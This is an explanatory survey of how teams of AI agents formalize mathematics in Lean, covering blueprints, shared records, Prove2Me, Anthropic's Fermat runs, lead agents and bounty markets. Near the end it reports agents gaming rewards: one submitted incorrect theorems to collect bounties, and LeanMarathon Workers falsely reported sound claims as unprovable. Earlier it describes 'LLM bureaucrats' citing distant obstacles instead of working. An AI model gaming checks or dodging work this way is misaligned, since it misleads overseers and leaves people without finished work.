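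Most of the system's success came from revising its blueprints. On PutnamBench, a collection of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, the system solved 200 with its first blueprint and 508 after up to 16 revisions. This is good evidence that models in 2026 could not reliably write a workable plan on the first attempt, even for competition problems, but could often repair one when they knew which lemmas had failed.

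| System and model | Benchmark | Setting | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Putnam 2025 | Two runs | 12 of 12 |
| LEAP, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lean-IMO-Bench, basic | Two runs | 25 of 30 |
| LEAP, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lean-IMO-Bench, advanced | Two runs | 17 of 30 |
| Goedel-Architect, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniF2F, mostly high-school problems | One blueprint, up to 8 revisions | 242 of 244 |
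| Goedel-Architect, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | PutnamBench | One blueprint, up to 16 revisions | 508 of 672 |
| Goedel-Architect, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | PutnamBench | Up to four attempts, with informal proofs | 597 of 672 |
| Goedel-Architect, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Putnam 2025 | Informal proofs from Gemini 3.1 Pro for four of the solved problems | 11 of 12 |
| Goedel-Architect, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | USAMO 2026 (US olympiad) | Informal proofs from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 6 |

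Putnam 2025 is the only competition with results for both systems, and it is weak evidence for comparing the two ways of splitting because the systems differ in other ways. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a much cheaper model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and LEAP had no informal proofs to start from. The USAMO problems are newer than the training data of every model Goedel-Architect used, so the models cannot have memorised the solutions, but there are only six problems.

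### Which method wastes less on dead ends?

Chung and colleagues argue that recursive splitting can keep pursuing a strategy that will never work. If the first split of a theorem is bad, a recursive system may keep splitting the subclaims it can't prove until it uses up its whole budget, without reconsidering the first split. In Goedel-Architect, a failed lemma leads to a revision of the whole blueprint, so the model can change its strategy after any round.

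Kung and colleagues observed such a loop when they switched off the review of new splits. On problem A5 of Putnam 2025, the model unfolded the definitions in a goal to get an intermediate lemma, then folded them up again and proposed a subclaim identical to the original goal. Lean accepted each step, the system treated the subclaim as new, and the cycle continued until the budget ran out. LEAP had solved the problem in two runs with the review, but the system failed in all eight runs without it. They tested only this one problem, which they chose because it was among the hardest, but the result shows that such loops occur and that a recursive system can guard against them.

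Drawing the whole blueprint first can also waste work, because the provers start on every lemma before anyone knows whether the theorem follows from them. If it doesn't, they may have proved lemmas that the next version of the plan doesn't use. LEAP avoids this by having Lean check the sketch before anyone works on the lemmas.

The published figures don't show which loss is greater. Chung and colleagues mainly compare their system with Hilbert, an earlier recursive system that solved 70.0% of PutnamBench. They estimate that Hilbert cost about $244 per problem, against $0.44 for their own system. Hilbert ran on a far more expensive model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, though they report that the difference in models does not explain their advantage. On the project page, they compare methods on 200 PutnamBench problems, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for every method. Writing whole proofs directly solved less than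 7%, a single agent with tools about 55%, and the blueprint method about 80%. This comparison fairly tests planning against no planning, but it doesn't include a recursive splitter.

LEVER is a recursive system that addresses dead ends in another way. Before working on a subclaim, a language model estimates what it will cost to prove. If the estimates for a split add up to more than the estimate for the goal itself, the system discards the split and asks for another. Jain and colleagues tested it on 80 PutnamBench problems with a budget of $3 each. It solved 96.3% of them, compared with 80.0% for a leading agent that used the same model but kept the whole proof in one long conversation. The average cost fell from $1.44 to $0.95. (They had picked problems that this agent had solved before, so the percentages are not comparable with those for all of PutnamBench.)

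But the savings came mainly from shorter conversations. An agent working on one subclaim doesn't have to reread everything about the others, and LEVER read less than half as much text as the single agent. Jain and colleagues report that the estimates rarely led LEVER to a cheaper strategy. When it abandoned a split, it lost whatever it had already spent on it.

These results suggest that choosing between recursion and a complete blueprint matters less than whether a failure far down in the graph can change a decision near the top. The blueprint method includes this kind of revision by design. LEAP and Gödel's Poetry can do it by backtracking, and *MerLean-Prover* can do it by turning a failed statement into a change to its plan. The criticism by Chung and colleagues would apply to a recursive system that only splits claims further.

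### What agents choose to work on

In all of these systems, a program decides when an agent should prove a lemma and when it should change the plan. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) studied what agents do when they can decide this themselves. They used the histories of commits (saved sets of changes) from nine Lean projects with up to 61 contributors each, including a long-running human formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. For each commit in which people changed Lean code, excluding merges of existing work, they gave an agent the project as it stood just before that commit.

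The agent was given the project's topic and asked to take the next step in advancing it. It could read the project's earlier history but not its later history, and it had no time limit. Gyevnár and DeDeo then compared its changes with what the human author had done. They tested three agents: Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Codex running GPT-5.2. In the table, "entries" are definitions, lemmas and theorems.

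| | Humans | Claude | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of modified entries that contained `sorry` | 19% | 92% | 80% | 59% |
| Share of edited entries unconnected to any other entry edited in the same commit | 38% | 77% | 69% | 82% |
| Median size of a modification, in characters | 20 | 150 | 84 | 103 |
| Entries removed, all projects together | 4,913 | 408 | 618 | 57 |

Given a free choice, the agents mostly looked for a marked gap and filled it with a block of proof. People made many small changes to connected parts of the argument and removed far more existing material. The agents also worked more at the edges of the dependency graph, near the basic definitions or the final theorems. They tended to avoid the densely connected middle, where people choose the intermediate lemmas and decide how to state them, so they did little to improve a split.

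The agents were also more likely to edit proofs whose text had low probability under a language model, and their edits made these proofs more conventional. But they tended to avoid entries whose statements had low probability.

Part of the pattern probably comes from the prompt. A `sorry` is the only explicit sign of unfinished work in a Lean file, and filling one is a reasonable reading of "take the next step". An agent told to look for badly stated lemmas might behave quite differently. The study also can't show that the markers caused the agents' choices, because Gyevnár and DeDeo did not add or remove any. All nine projects were public before the models came out, so the agents may have seen what the human authors did next. That should have made their choices more like the humans', so the real differences may be larger.

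People often leave a gap open on purpose. They may expect the statement to change, know that it is false as written, or be waiting for a result from elsewhere. The agents seldom took this into account. The human authors later changed the statements of between 25% (Codex) and 48% (Claude) of the gaps the agents chose to work on. Statements change often in a young project, so the rate might not have been much lower for gaps picked at random. Still, a proof of the old statement may not help prove the new one, and an agent can't tell from a bare `sorry` whether the author wants it filled.

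## Keeping a shared record of what is proved and what is open

An agent that finds a bare `sorry` learns only that a proof is missing. Another agent may have already discovered that the statement is false, but that helps the group only if the others can read about it. Agents on a large project need a record outside themselves, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time and an agent starting a new run remembers nothing of earlier ones.

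Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, describe how agents at Meta formalized a graduate textbook in Lean. The team first tried a simpler arrangement on a research preprint. One agent wrote all the definitions and theorem statements, started a prover for each theorem and merged the proofs as they came in. This worked for simple preprints and single book chapters, but the supervising agent's context was too small for anything larger.

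A record for a longer project has to contain at least the following:

- Statements in their exact formal wording, so that agents working on related claims assume the same thing.
- Proofs, so that finished work outlasts the agent that wrote it.
- Dependencies, which determine what a proof may use and what someone has to recheck after a change.
- The status of each claim: open, proved, disproved, or not meant to be proved at all.
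- Notes on failed approaches, counterexamples and obstacles.

Some claims are not meant to be proved, which is easy to forget. The textbook cites several theorems without proving them. If an agent wrote such a theorem in Lean without marking it as cited, it looked like any other gap, and provers started work on it despite instructions not to. For Kasteleyn's formula, which counts the ways to cover a rectangular board with dominoes, they began to develop a whole theory that the project didn't need.

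### A shared repository with an issue tracker

The textbook was Darij Grinberg's introduction to algebraic combinatorics, which has more than 500 pages and covers material mostly missing from Mathlib. For the full run, Gloeckle and colleagues kept the record in an ordinary Git repository. Git is a program that stores every version of a project's files and lets people work on separate copies, called branches. The main branch held the official state of the project. An agent worked on its own branch and then submitted a pull request, a proposal to add its changes to the main branch.

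| Role | Task | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sketcher | Write a chapter's definitions and statements in Lean, with `sorry` for the proofs | 85 |
| Prover | Fill in missing proofs | 8,704 |
| Mathematical reviewer | Compare the statements with the book | 6,797 |
| Engineering reviewer | Check naming, documentation and the structure of the code | 6,805 |
| Maintainer | Work on one issue from the tracker | 6,467 |
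| Triage | Find issues that other work has already resolved | 550 |
| Scan | Look for problems across the whole project | 307 |
| Progress | Follow the main theorems and keep the project from drifting | 331 |

The issue tracker was a folder of short text files in the same repository. An issue might be a request to replace a placeholder with a real definition and repair every proof that used it, to find a proof that needed fewer hypotheses, or to restructure a proof that kept producing false subclaims. Agents edited these files the same way they edited Lean code, so a single pull request could add a proof and mark an issue as resolved, and the reviewers checked both changes.

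A pull request could enter the main branch only if both reviewers approved it, it did not conflict with other changes and the whole project still compiled. Otherwise, it usually went back to the agent with an explanation, for up to ten rounds. Either reviewer could also reject it outright, for example if it repeated an existing result. Most pull requests were only around a hundred lines long, so they were quick to review.

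The run took a week and used Claude Opus 4.5. Gloeckle and colleagues chose 340 definitions and theorems as targets, and the agents formalized all of them in about 130,000 lines of Lean. The people on the team spot-checked key statements but did not compare every statement with the book.

The record was less successful at directing agents to work they could finish. About 3,500 runs added a change to the main branch, while about 4,700 ended with the agent reporting that something else had to happen first. Agents often noted which tasks depended on which, although nobody had asked them to, but the program that launched the agents didn't use these notes and put blocked tasks back in line. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest using a dependency graph of the tasks to determine the order in which agents start.

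Recording a problem also did not ensure that anyone solved it. Two parts of the project had different definitions of the Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for changing some entries in a table of numbers, and both were wrong. Some agents proved lemmas that happened to hold under the wrong definitions. Others found that lemmas were false and filed issues with counterexamples, but none of them investigated the problem across the project. When agents had strict instructions to document obstacles, some became what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats", explaining at length why a distant issue prevented them from working. With looser instructions, agents took more initiative but also duplicated more code and used more mismatched conventions.

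### Why changes have to queue

A Lean file imports the files whose results it uses. If someone changes a file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Chen and colleagues point out that this happens even if the author changed only a proof and not the statement. In a large project, a small correction to a file that many others depend on can therefore take a lot of computing time.

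Two changes that compile separately can also fail to compile once both are merged. For example, one agent might rename a lemma while another, on its own branch, writes a proof that uses the old name. A merge queue prevents this by testing each change against the latest main branch before adding it.

The textbook project had one queue, which handled one pull request at a time. When many agents were active, a pull request could wait so long that it was no longer compatible with the main branch, and the agent had to update it and queue again. Some agents gave up and filed an issue instead. The system then assigned maintainers to these issues, and the maintainers' changes joined the same queue. Mathlib reduces such delays with a program that tests several changes as a batch and, if the batch fails, splits it to find the change responsible.

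### Fixed statements with separate proofs

Prove2Me avoids most of this recompiling by storing statements and proofs separately. Each theorem has a card with a description in ordinary language, the imports it needs and the formal statement, which ends in `sorry`. The card can also include subject tags and a link to the theorem's source paper or textbook. Each card is tied to a particular version of Lean and Mathlib, and the platform accepts it once it compiles in that version.

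To prove a theorem, an agent uploads a separate file containing a theorem named `solution`. The platform can check the proof automatically because every expression in Lean has a type. The number 5 has type ℕ, for example, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. The platform compiles the file and checks that the type of `solution` matches the statement on the card and that the file contains no `sorry` and no new axioms. For a disproof, the type must be the negation of the statement. The agent must also explain the idea of the proof in ordinary language.

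A proof sketch has the same form, but it imports other cards, which may still be open. For the size claim in Euclid's proof, which says that every prime factor of N! + 1 is larger than N, an agent could submit this sketch:

```
import Theorems.Thm_factorials
import Theorems.Thm_neighbours

theorem solution (N p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime)
    (h : p ∣ N.factorial + 1) : N < p := by
  by_contra hle
  have hN := factorials N p hp.pos (not_lt.mp hle)
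  exact neighbours N p hp.one_lt hN h
```

The two imports are the arrows of the dependency graph, and the last three lines are Euclid's argument for this claim in Lean.

When the platform accepts this sketch, the size claim stays open because its two imports are open. If one agent proves the factorials claim and another later proves the neighbours claim, the platform marks the size claim as proved and then checks any sketch that imports it. If the prime-factor claim is already proved, the platform marks Euclid's theorem as proved too. A circular argument cannot be marked as proved in this way, because each claim in the circle would need another to be proved first.

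Nobody has to recompile the higher-level sketches after any of these steps, because a sketch uses only the statements of its imports, and nobody can change those statements. Agents can therefore submit proofs in any order without a merge queue.

The drawback is that nobody can correct a published statement. When an agent disproved the `gotsman_linial` lemma, the group had to publish a new card and a new sketch that used it. In a deep graph, a change to a statement can require new versions of several claims above it. Whoever starts a Prove2Me project can reduce this risk by keeping the main statements in an editable draft until they have confirmed each one.

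Separate files also make a proof longer, because each must contain everything needed to compile on its own. Of the roughly 13 million lines in Anthropic's first Fermat proof, about 2.5 million are generated boilerplate, and many others repeat lemmas found elsewhere in the proof. Separate files are also laborious to update. Claude reported in an assessment for Anthropic after the run that moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed about a quarter of the proof files and that 5,672 of them needed individual repairs.

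| | Textbook repository | Prove2Me |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a statement | Edit it and repair whatever depends on it | Publish a new card and new sketches that use it |
| Accepting a proof | Two reviews, a build of the project and the merge queue | An automatic comparison with the card |
| Finding open work | `sorry` placeholders and issues | Open cards in the dependency graph |
| Keeping notes | Issue files and comments in the code | Descriptions, explanations of proofs and a discussion channel |

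### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's August 2026 run was a far larger test of the fixed-card design. It began as an experiment by Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University had helped develop Prove2Me. Several attempts without the platform failed. The agents had some early success, but Anthropic reports that they soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind Prove2Me, adds that they duplicated work. Work from these attempts still makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

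The team then switched to Prove2Me and a new program for running the agents. The successful run started early on 7 August. Later that day, the team's one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem went to the top of the graph. Agents added and proved the claims below it, using the graph to decide what to attempt next. By the second day they had proved about 2,100 theorems, and on the sixth they passed 10,000.

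The count of proved theorems fell on the seventh day, although no work was lost. It included only theorems that the final result depended on, and the agents had rearranged part of the graph so that the result no longer depended on some proved theorems. The agents could therefore change the plan without changing a given card.

The agents also kept a shared plan with estimates of how long each part would take, which were often wrong. On the morning of the fifth day, the plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, a result about elliptic curves, but the agents finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent took a little over two hours to complete a step estimated at weeks, mainly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part. Other estimates were too low. One agent had labelled a lemma as a few days' work, but another noticed that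 the lemma's proof needed a theorem of Ribet's, which was listed in the plan as months of work.

False statements still turned up late in the run. On the ninth day, the agents discovered one, corrected it and finished the branch in under three hours. One agent labelled the claim at the top of that branch "P2 v6" in its notes, which suggests that the agents had already replaced it several times. Two days later, one agent approved a false lemma. Before anyone tried to prove it, a second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about.

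At 10 p.m. on 17 August, the platform accepted a proof of the last open statement. Within seconds, the "proved" status spread up through two of the deepest parts of the argument to Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents had proved about 30,300 theorems, roughly 800 more than the final proof uses. They had generated about six billion output tokens (words or parts of words) with an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Prove2Me had checked each card separately, so Anthropic still had to recompile and recheck the whole proof.

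Apart from writing the goal, people gave the agents only general guidance. Peng sometimes set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon, and the team occasionally offered encouragement. But the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. They followed an exposition of the proof by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two other Lean projects. People also recognised that the first attempts had failed and chose a different way to organise the agents.

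It is hard to tell how much of the success was due to Prove2Me. The team changed the program that ran the agents at the same time as it changed the record, and Anthropic does not report how long the failed attempts lasted or which models were used in them. Peng also had a stake in both the experiment and the platform. Anthropic's later run with 1,000 agents proved the theorem again with a shared main branch instead of fixed cards, though it began with statements and lemmas from the first run. The two runs are better evidence for giving agents a common set of precise statements than for making those statements impossible to edit.

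### When the record is out of date

A few minutes after the Fermat proof was complete, one agent was still relying on an earlier query of the platform that showed the theorem's last step as open. It noticed that the step now appeared as proved and queried the platform again before drawing any conclusions. The outdated result did no harm, but an agent that relies on one for longer can spend hours proving something already proved.

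Mistakes can last much longer when people copy information by hand. In an ordinary blueprint, such as the one for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, someone has to record which lemmas a proof uses and whether its Lean version is complete. The Lean code can later change while the blueprint stays the same.

*LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes this information from the code instead. People tag the definitions and theorems they want in the blueprint and can add an explanation in ordinary language. The tool follows the names used in each statement and proof to find its dependencies, and checks for `sorry` to see whether the proof is complete. If a proof has no gap of its own but uses an unproved lemma, the blueprint shows the proof as finished and the lemma as open. An unwritten proof has no names to follow, so the author can list the expected lemmas beside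 the `sorry`.

Zhu and colleagues converted five existing Lean projects and found errors in their handwritten blueprints. One blueprint included a theorem that the project did not use, because the code relied on a related one instead. Another marked a theorem as unused although other proofs depended on it. Some didn't show that a result was already in Mathlib. Hand-kept records can evidently diverge from the code even in projects run by experts, though Zhu and colleagues don't report how often these errors occurred.

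A generated dependency graph can also reveal a misstated lemma. In a project on prime numbers, Terence Tao noticed that an AI-written proof of one lemma did not depend on any of the lemmas around it. The lemma's statement turned out to be valid Lean that did not express the intended claim. A handwritten graph would probably have shown the dependencies people expected, making the problem harder to see.

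*Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mathematicians who want to direct agents while they work. Whenever someone opens the blueprint, Lea works out each lemma's status from Lean's latest result for its proof, so there is no separate label to keep up to date.

Someone may still change a claim after the agent has proved it. To detect this, Lea's extension for Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, computes a short code called a fingerprint from the text of the claim, its dependencies and any guidance from the author. If any of these change, the fingerprint changes too, and Lea marks the old result as stale.

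Patel and colleagues give the example of a paper that claims "If d divides n, then d ≤ n" for natural numbers. An agent disproves this using n = 0, which every number divides. The author adds the condition that n is at least 1, which makes the disproof stale, and a new run proves the corrected claim. The definition of "divides" hasn't changed, so the author does not have to review it again. If the definition had changed, Lea would have rebuilt the results that depend on it and reported which ones still worked.

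Patel and colleagues tested Lea in one case study, in which a mathematician directed an agent and its helpers through a proof about partitions of whole numbers. Lea does not yet let several mathematicians work on a project at once, so its methods have not been tested with groups like those that formalized the textbook or Fermat's Last Theorem.

Neither tool can keep notes up to date. Lean can check whether a proof is complete, but not whether an obstacle described in an issue still exists. During the textbook run, triage agents looked for issues that were already resolved, but their instructions were too general to find the deeper problems. Gloeckle and colleagues paused work a few times and had separate agents report in detail on each unfinished target, its gaps and what was blocking it. These agents also cleared out stale issues, worked out the dependencies and wrote a summary for the others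 to start from. A larger share of runs succeeded afterwards, but the team was also changing the prompts and code, so the cleanup may not have been the only reason.

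## Deciding which agent works on what

The program that launched agents for Meta's textbook project ignored the dependencies between tasks, so it often sent agents to work they couldn't finish yet. A group can leave the choice of tasks to a lead agent, to a program with fixed rules, to the workers themselves or to a market in which proofs earn rewards. Each method relies on different information and tends to fail in its own way:

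| Who or what decides | What it requires | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | Reports from the workers and some idea of what is hard | The lead misjudges difficulty, or workers wait for instructions |
| Fixed program | A dependency graph with correct statements | The program keeps assigning work on a plan that can't succeed |
| The workers | A current list of open and claimed tasks | Several agents pick the same task, or nobody picks an important one |
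| Bounties | A sensible price for each claim | Agents pursue overpriced claims or race for the same reward |

Many projects mix these methods, and some change from one to another along the way.

### One lead agent and 999 helpers

In Anthropic's second formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, one lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the agents received the 60 statements, the definitions those statements use, the 47 lemmas from August, and a one-sentence sketch of the classical route. Anthropic told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. It gave no other guidance on how to organise the team.

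Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, without internet access. In earlier trials, Anthropic had put each team on a single machine, and more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Agents on separate machines can't see each other's files, so Anthropic gave them a shared Git repository for the Lean code and an SQL database that all of them could search and change.

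The database had no tables for organising the work until the lead made some. According to the Russian-language press report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа*, the lead created five in the first ten minutes, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. The lead's first groups had 16 or 17 helpers each, which matches an equal division of 999 helpers among 60 statements. The lead therefore apparently did not try to assign more helpers to the harder statements at this stage.

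The lead changed the assignment after about 27 minutes, when the team had proved three statements. The helpers considered 47 of the others (not the 47 lemmas from August) too hard for the time they had, so the lead postponed those and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten. This raised the average from about 17 helpers per statement to nearly 100. The agents proved all ten in about 70 minutes and then returned to the harder ones.

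After that, the helpers gradually began to create subtasks and take them without waiting for the lead. Something like this was probably unavoidable with a team of this size, because the lead would have had about 103 seconds for each helper if it had divided the whole run equally among them.

The lead moved about 750 helpers to the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which had 2,418 subtasks, only when little else remained. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at less than 1%.

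This one theorem therefore determined when the run ended. Putting more helpers on it earlier might have shortened the run, but only if they had found enough independent subtasks to work on. The software around the agents also helped the lead keep the team going by sending it 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to continue.

### Why the two Fermat runs are hard to compare

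The November team finished in 28.7 hours, compared with 11 days for the August team. Martin reports that it also used a third as many output tokens (about two billion) and wrote a proof a seventh as long (just under two million lines). The November team had several advantages besides its lead agent and simpler tools, so those two changes alone may not explain the improvement.

The second team's starting material mattered most. The August team had to work out its own intermediate statements, while the second team began with 59 milestones on a route that agents had already completed. If the proofs of the 47 lemmas depended on many smaller results, the lemmas also saved the team the work of proving those.

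The team also had a newer model and at least ten times as many agents. The difference in proof length is partly due to storage, since the August proof included millions of lines of boilerplate. To measure the effect of the lead agent, Anthropic would have to give the same model, statements and lemmas to a second team of the same size that chose its own tasks. Martin calls the run a toy experiment, but it does show that a lead agent can set up a workable system for a thousand agents when it has precise statements to assign.

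### A program that works through the graph

In *LeanMarathon*, a system for formalizing whole research papers, a program decides when agents start and what they work on. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, give four kinds of agent separate jobs:

- The Blueprinter reads the paper and writes a Lean file with the definitions, lemmas and main theorems, leaving the proofs open.
- The Target-Reviewer compares the main theorems with the statements that people supplied. It can report a mismatch but can't edit anything.
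- A Worker proves one lemma or theorem, or reports what is wrong with it.
- The Refiner repairs problems that the others have reported, which may involve several lemmas.

The program settles the main statements first. The Target-Reviewer and the Refiner take turns until the reviewer has no more complaints, and then Workers start on proofs. An error in a main theorem takes a few edits to fix at this stage, but if it were found later, the Workers might already have proved dozens of lemmas for the wrong theorem.

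From then on, the program works in rounds, each time finding all the open leaves and assigning a separate Worker to each. For Euclid's proof, three Workers would take the prime-factor, factorials and neighbours claims in the first round, one Worker would prove the size claim in the second, and another would prove the theorem in the third.

Before attempting a proof, a Worker checks whether the Lean statement matches its ordinary-language description and provides what the later proofs need. It then looks for an easy counterexample, for instance by trying small numbers or extreme cases. In one run, a Worker found that an estimate, as written, would imply 1 ≤ 0 in a certain case. If the statement passes these checks, the Worker corrects the description where necessary and attempts the proof.

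A Worker may add helper lemmas directly before its own claim, but the editing tool rejects changes to the claim's formal statement or to other parts of the file. Workers can therefore edit the same file simultaneously without overwriting each other's proofs. Over three runs, the system accepted 135 proofs from Workers, up to 16 of them in one round, and none caused a merge conflict.

Once every Worker in a round has finished, the Refiner deals with the problems they reported, and the program recomputes the open leaves. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two 2026 papers about questions posed by Paul Erdős. One is about sums that are irrational, and the other is mostly about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The runs below are named after the questions, and all used GPT-5.5.

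| | Erdős–Graham | Problem 1196 | Problems 164 and 1217 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target theorems, all proved | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Rounds | 19 | 17 | 40 |
| Workers started | 58 | 33 | 111 |
| Workers' proofs accepted | 44 | 25 | 66 |
| Cost | $257 | $189 | $624 |

The agents proved 258 lemmas and theorems. About two thirds of the Workers delivered an accepted proof, although the program assigned only claims that looked ready. A dependency graph shows whether the facts a proof is expected to use are available, but the proof may also need facts that the plan omits, and the claim itself may be false.

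Working in rounds also makes agents wait. Suppose the prime-factor claim in Euclid's proof took ten hours and the other two took ten minutes. The size claim doesn't use the prime-factor claim, so it would be ready to prove after ten minutes, but no Worker could start on it until the round ended. A program that recomputed the open leaves after each accepted proof would avoid this delay, but it would have to repair the plan while other agents were still working from it.

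*Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 2* (2026) describes a pipeline that a state machine coordinates. A state machine is a program that moves between defined states according to fixed rules. For example, it might go from "prove" to "repair" whenever Lean rejects a file. Six agents do the mathematics, including splitting a theorem, looking for counterexamples, proving the lemmas separately and building whatever the library lacks. The program passes their diagnostic output from one agent to the next unchanged, so no agent can distort an error message by summarising it.

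The developers entered the pipeline in a theoretical computer science competition at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. By their own check, it solved 30 of the 34 problems but earned only 600 of the 1,000 points, so the solved problems were worth 20 points on average and the four unsolved ones 100. If the points reflect difficulty, fixed coordination was enough for most of the problems but not for the hardest. The result doesn't show whether a lead agent would have done better with the same six helpers.

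### Letting agents choose

The agents in Anthropic's August run chose most of their own work from the dependency graph. This way, nobody has to understand the whole proof before assigning a task. But two agents may choose the same lemma, so they need a way to claim it.

The database in the November run served this purpose. If helpers first read the list and then recorded their choice in a separate step, two of them could see that task 97 was free before either had claimed it. A database can combine the check and the claim in one command. A simplified version might look like this:

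```
UPDATE tasks
SET owner = 'helper 412'
WHERE id = 97 AND owner IS NULL;
```

The command makes helper 412 the owner of task 97 if the task has no owner yet. If another helper sends a similar command at the same moment, the database runs one first. The second command changes nothing because the task already has an owner, so the helper that sent it knows to look for another task. The Equational Theories Project used a script on GitHub in a similar way for its human contributors.

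Claims prevent agents from unknowingly choosing the same task, but they don't ensure that important tasks get chosen. The agents that Gyevnár and DeDeo studied preferred marked gaps and tended to avoid the densely connected middle of the graph. A lead agent or a person can correct for this by setting priorities, as Tianyi Peng sometimes did in August.

Agents can also specialise without being told to. Brown and colleagues gave four agents the same files, rules and list of theorems from algebraic topology, the study of shapes through algebra. Bob worked mostly on how paths and loops can be deformed into each other, Charlie took many of the results about circles, disks and projective spaces, Alice worked on joining paths, and Dave concentrated on group theory. No area had contributions from all four. Brown and colleagues think the agents specialised because of their first lemmas, the differences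 between their models and a system for reserving theorems, which was part of a larger experiment with bounties.

### Paying agents for proofs

In that experiment, from February 2026, the four agents earned play money by proving theorems from the second part of James Munkres's textbook *Topology* in a proof checker called Megalodon. Two ran OpenAI's Codex 5.3, and the others ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hales had offered bounties for parts of the Kepler proof. Brown and colleagues hoped that a market would be more flexible than a detailed plan made in advance.

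Before the agents started, Claude Opus 4.6 spent about eight hours translating the roughly 200 pages into 230 definitions and 393 theorem statements. It also set a bounty for each theorem by estimating the length of a textbook proof, the difficulty from 1 to 10, and the cost at $100 an hour, assuming all earlier theorems were already proved. The bounties totaled about 45,000 units.

An agent could reserve a theorem for 24 hours by paying 10% of the theorem's bounty. If another agent proved the theorem in that time, the bounty still went to the agent that had reserved it, so others had little reason to work on it. Each agent could hold up to ten reservations at once. An agent could also state a new lemma and offer a bounty to whoever proved it.

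These rewards gave agents a motive to cheat, for example by making a theorem easier. A script therefore checked that existing definitions and statements were unchanged, and Megalodon would not mark a proof as complete if it depended on an unfinished one. At one point Charlie used the wrong version of Megalodon, submitted incorrect theorems and collected bounties for them. Brown and colleagues noticed this during a manual check, reset its balance and tightened the rules.

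The agents produced about 102,000 lines in 63 hours, or 39,000 a day. In an earlier project on the first part of the same book, a single agent averaged about 7,000 lines a day. Brown and colleagues call this a rough comparison and warn that the number of lines does not measure mathematical value. The agents completed 21 theorems with proofs of more than 400 lines each, along with every result those proofs depended on. Some of their longest proofs, one of them over 6,000 lines, still relied on unfinished results.

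The market for new lemmas stayed small. The bounties that Brown and colleagues could trace to a particular agent totaled 709 units, less than 2% of the value of the original bounties. The agents that offered these bounties earned back 279 units by proving the lemmas themselves, and other agents earned 114. Most of the remaining 316 units were still on offer at the end. Agents built on each other's results, but usually without paying for them.

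One example is the theorem that the fundamental group is in fact a group. The fundamental group consists of the loops in a space that start and end at a chosen point, with loops counted as the same if one can be deformed into the other. The theorem had a difficulty rating of 5 and a bounty of 100 units. Alice collected the bounty, but the proof used earlier results by both Alice and Bob, some of which had no bounty. An agent working only to increase its balance would have had no direct reason to prove those.

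Competition also wasted work. Bob had written 3,716 lines of a nearly complete proof but could not reserve the theorem because Bob already held ten reservations. Alice replaced the draft with a finished proof and took the bounty. The agents used about $150 worth of subscriptions in total, so the wasted work cost little, but a market that rewards only the last step could discourage long proofs.

The experiment shows that agents can keep working in one repository under market rules. Brown and colleagues did not run the same four agents without bounties, so it is unclear whether the rewards made them work faster. Some of the division of labour might also have appeared with free reservations.

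### Bad estimates and when to reassign

Wrong prices distorted what the agents worked on. Munkres's book gives no proofs for its exercises, so there was little basis for estimating how long those proofs would be. Charlie wrote 800 lines for one exercise and earned 10 units. Brown and colleagues then told the agents to avoid exercises as much as possible, but six of the 21 long theorems the agents had completed were exercises. A group that sets prices in advance therefore needs a way to revise them.

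Estimates in the August Fermat run were often far too high or too low. Before looking for a proof in detail, nobody can know whether earlier work already contains the hard part or whether the proof needs another large theorem. In November, the agents proved all 47 statements that the helpers had considered too hard, including the one with an estimated chance of less than 1%.

The November estimates were still useful for deciding what to do first. The lead followed them and got ten statements finished in little over an hour. The theorem would have gone unproved if the lead had treated the estimates as reasons to give up. An agent's estimate may also be a poor guide to what a group can do, since a lemma that is too large for 17 agents may be manageable once 750 have split it into small pieces.

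If a high estimate lets an agent abandon a task, the agent may start producing high estimates. An earlier version of LeanMarathon allowed Workers to report a claim as unprovable when they expected its proof to exceed a certain number of lines. Zhang and colleagues found that Workers exploited this rule to return claims that had no defect. The current version doesn't accept length as a reason and requires concrete evidence, such as a counterexample, a contradiction in Lean or a statement that doesn't match its description. If the proof only needs another lemma, the Worker has to add it.

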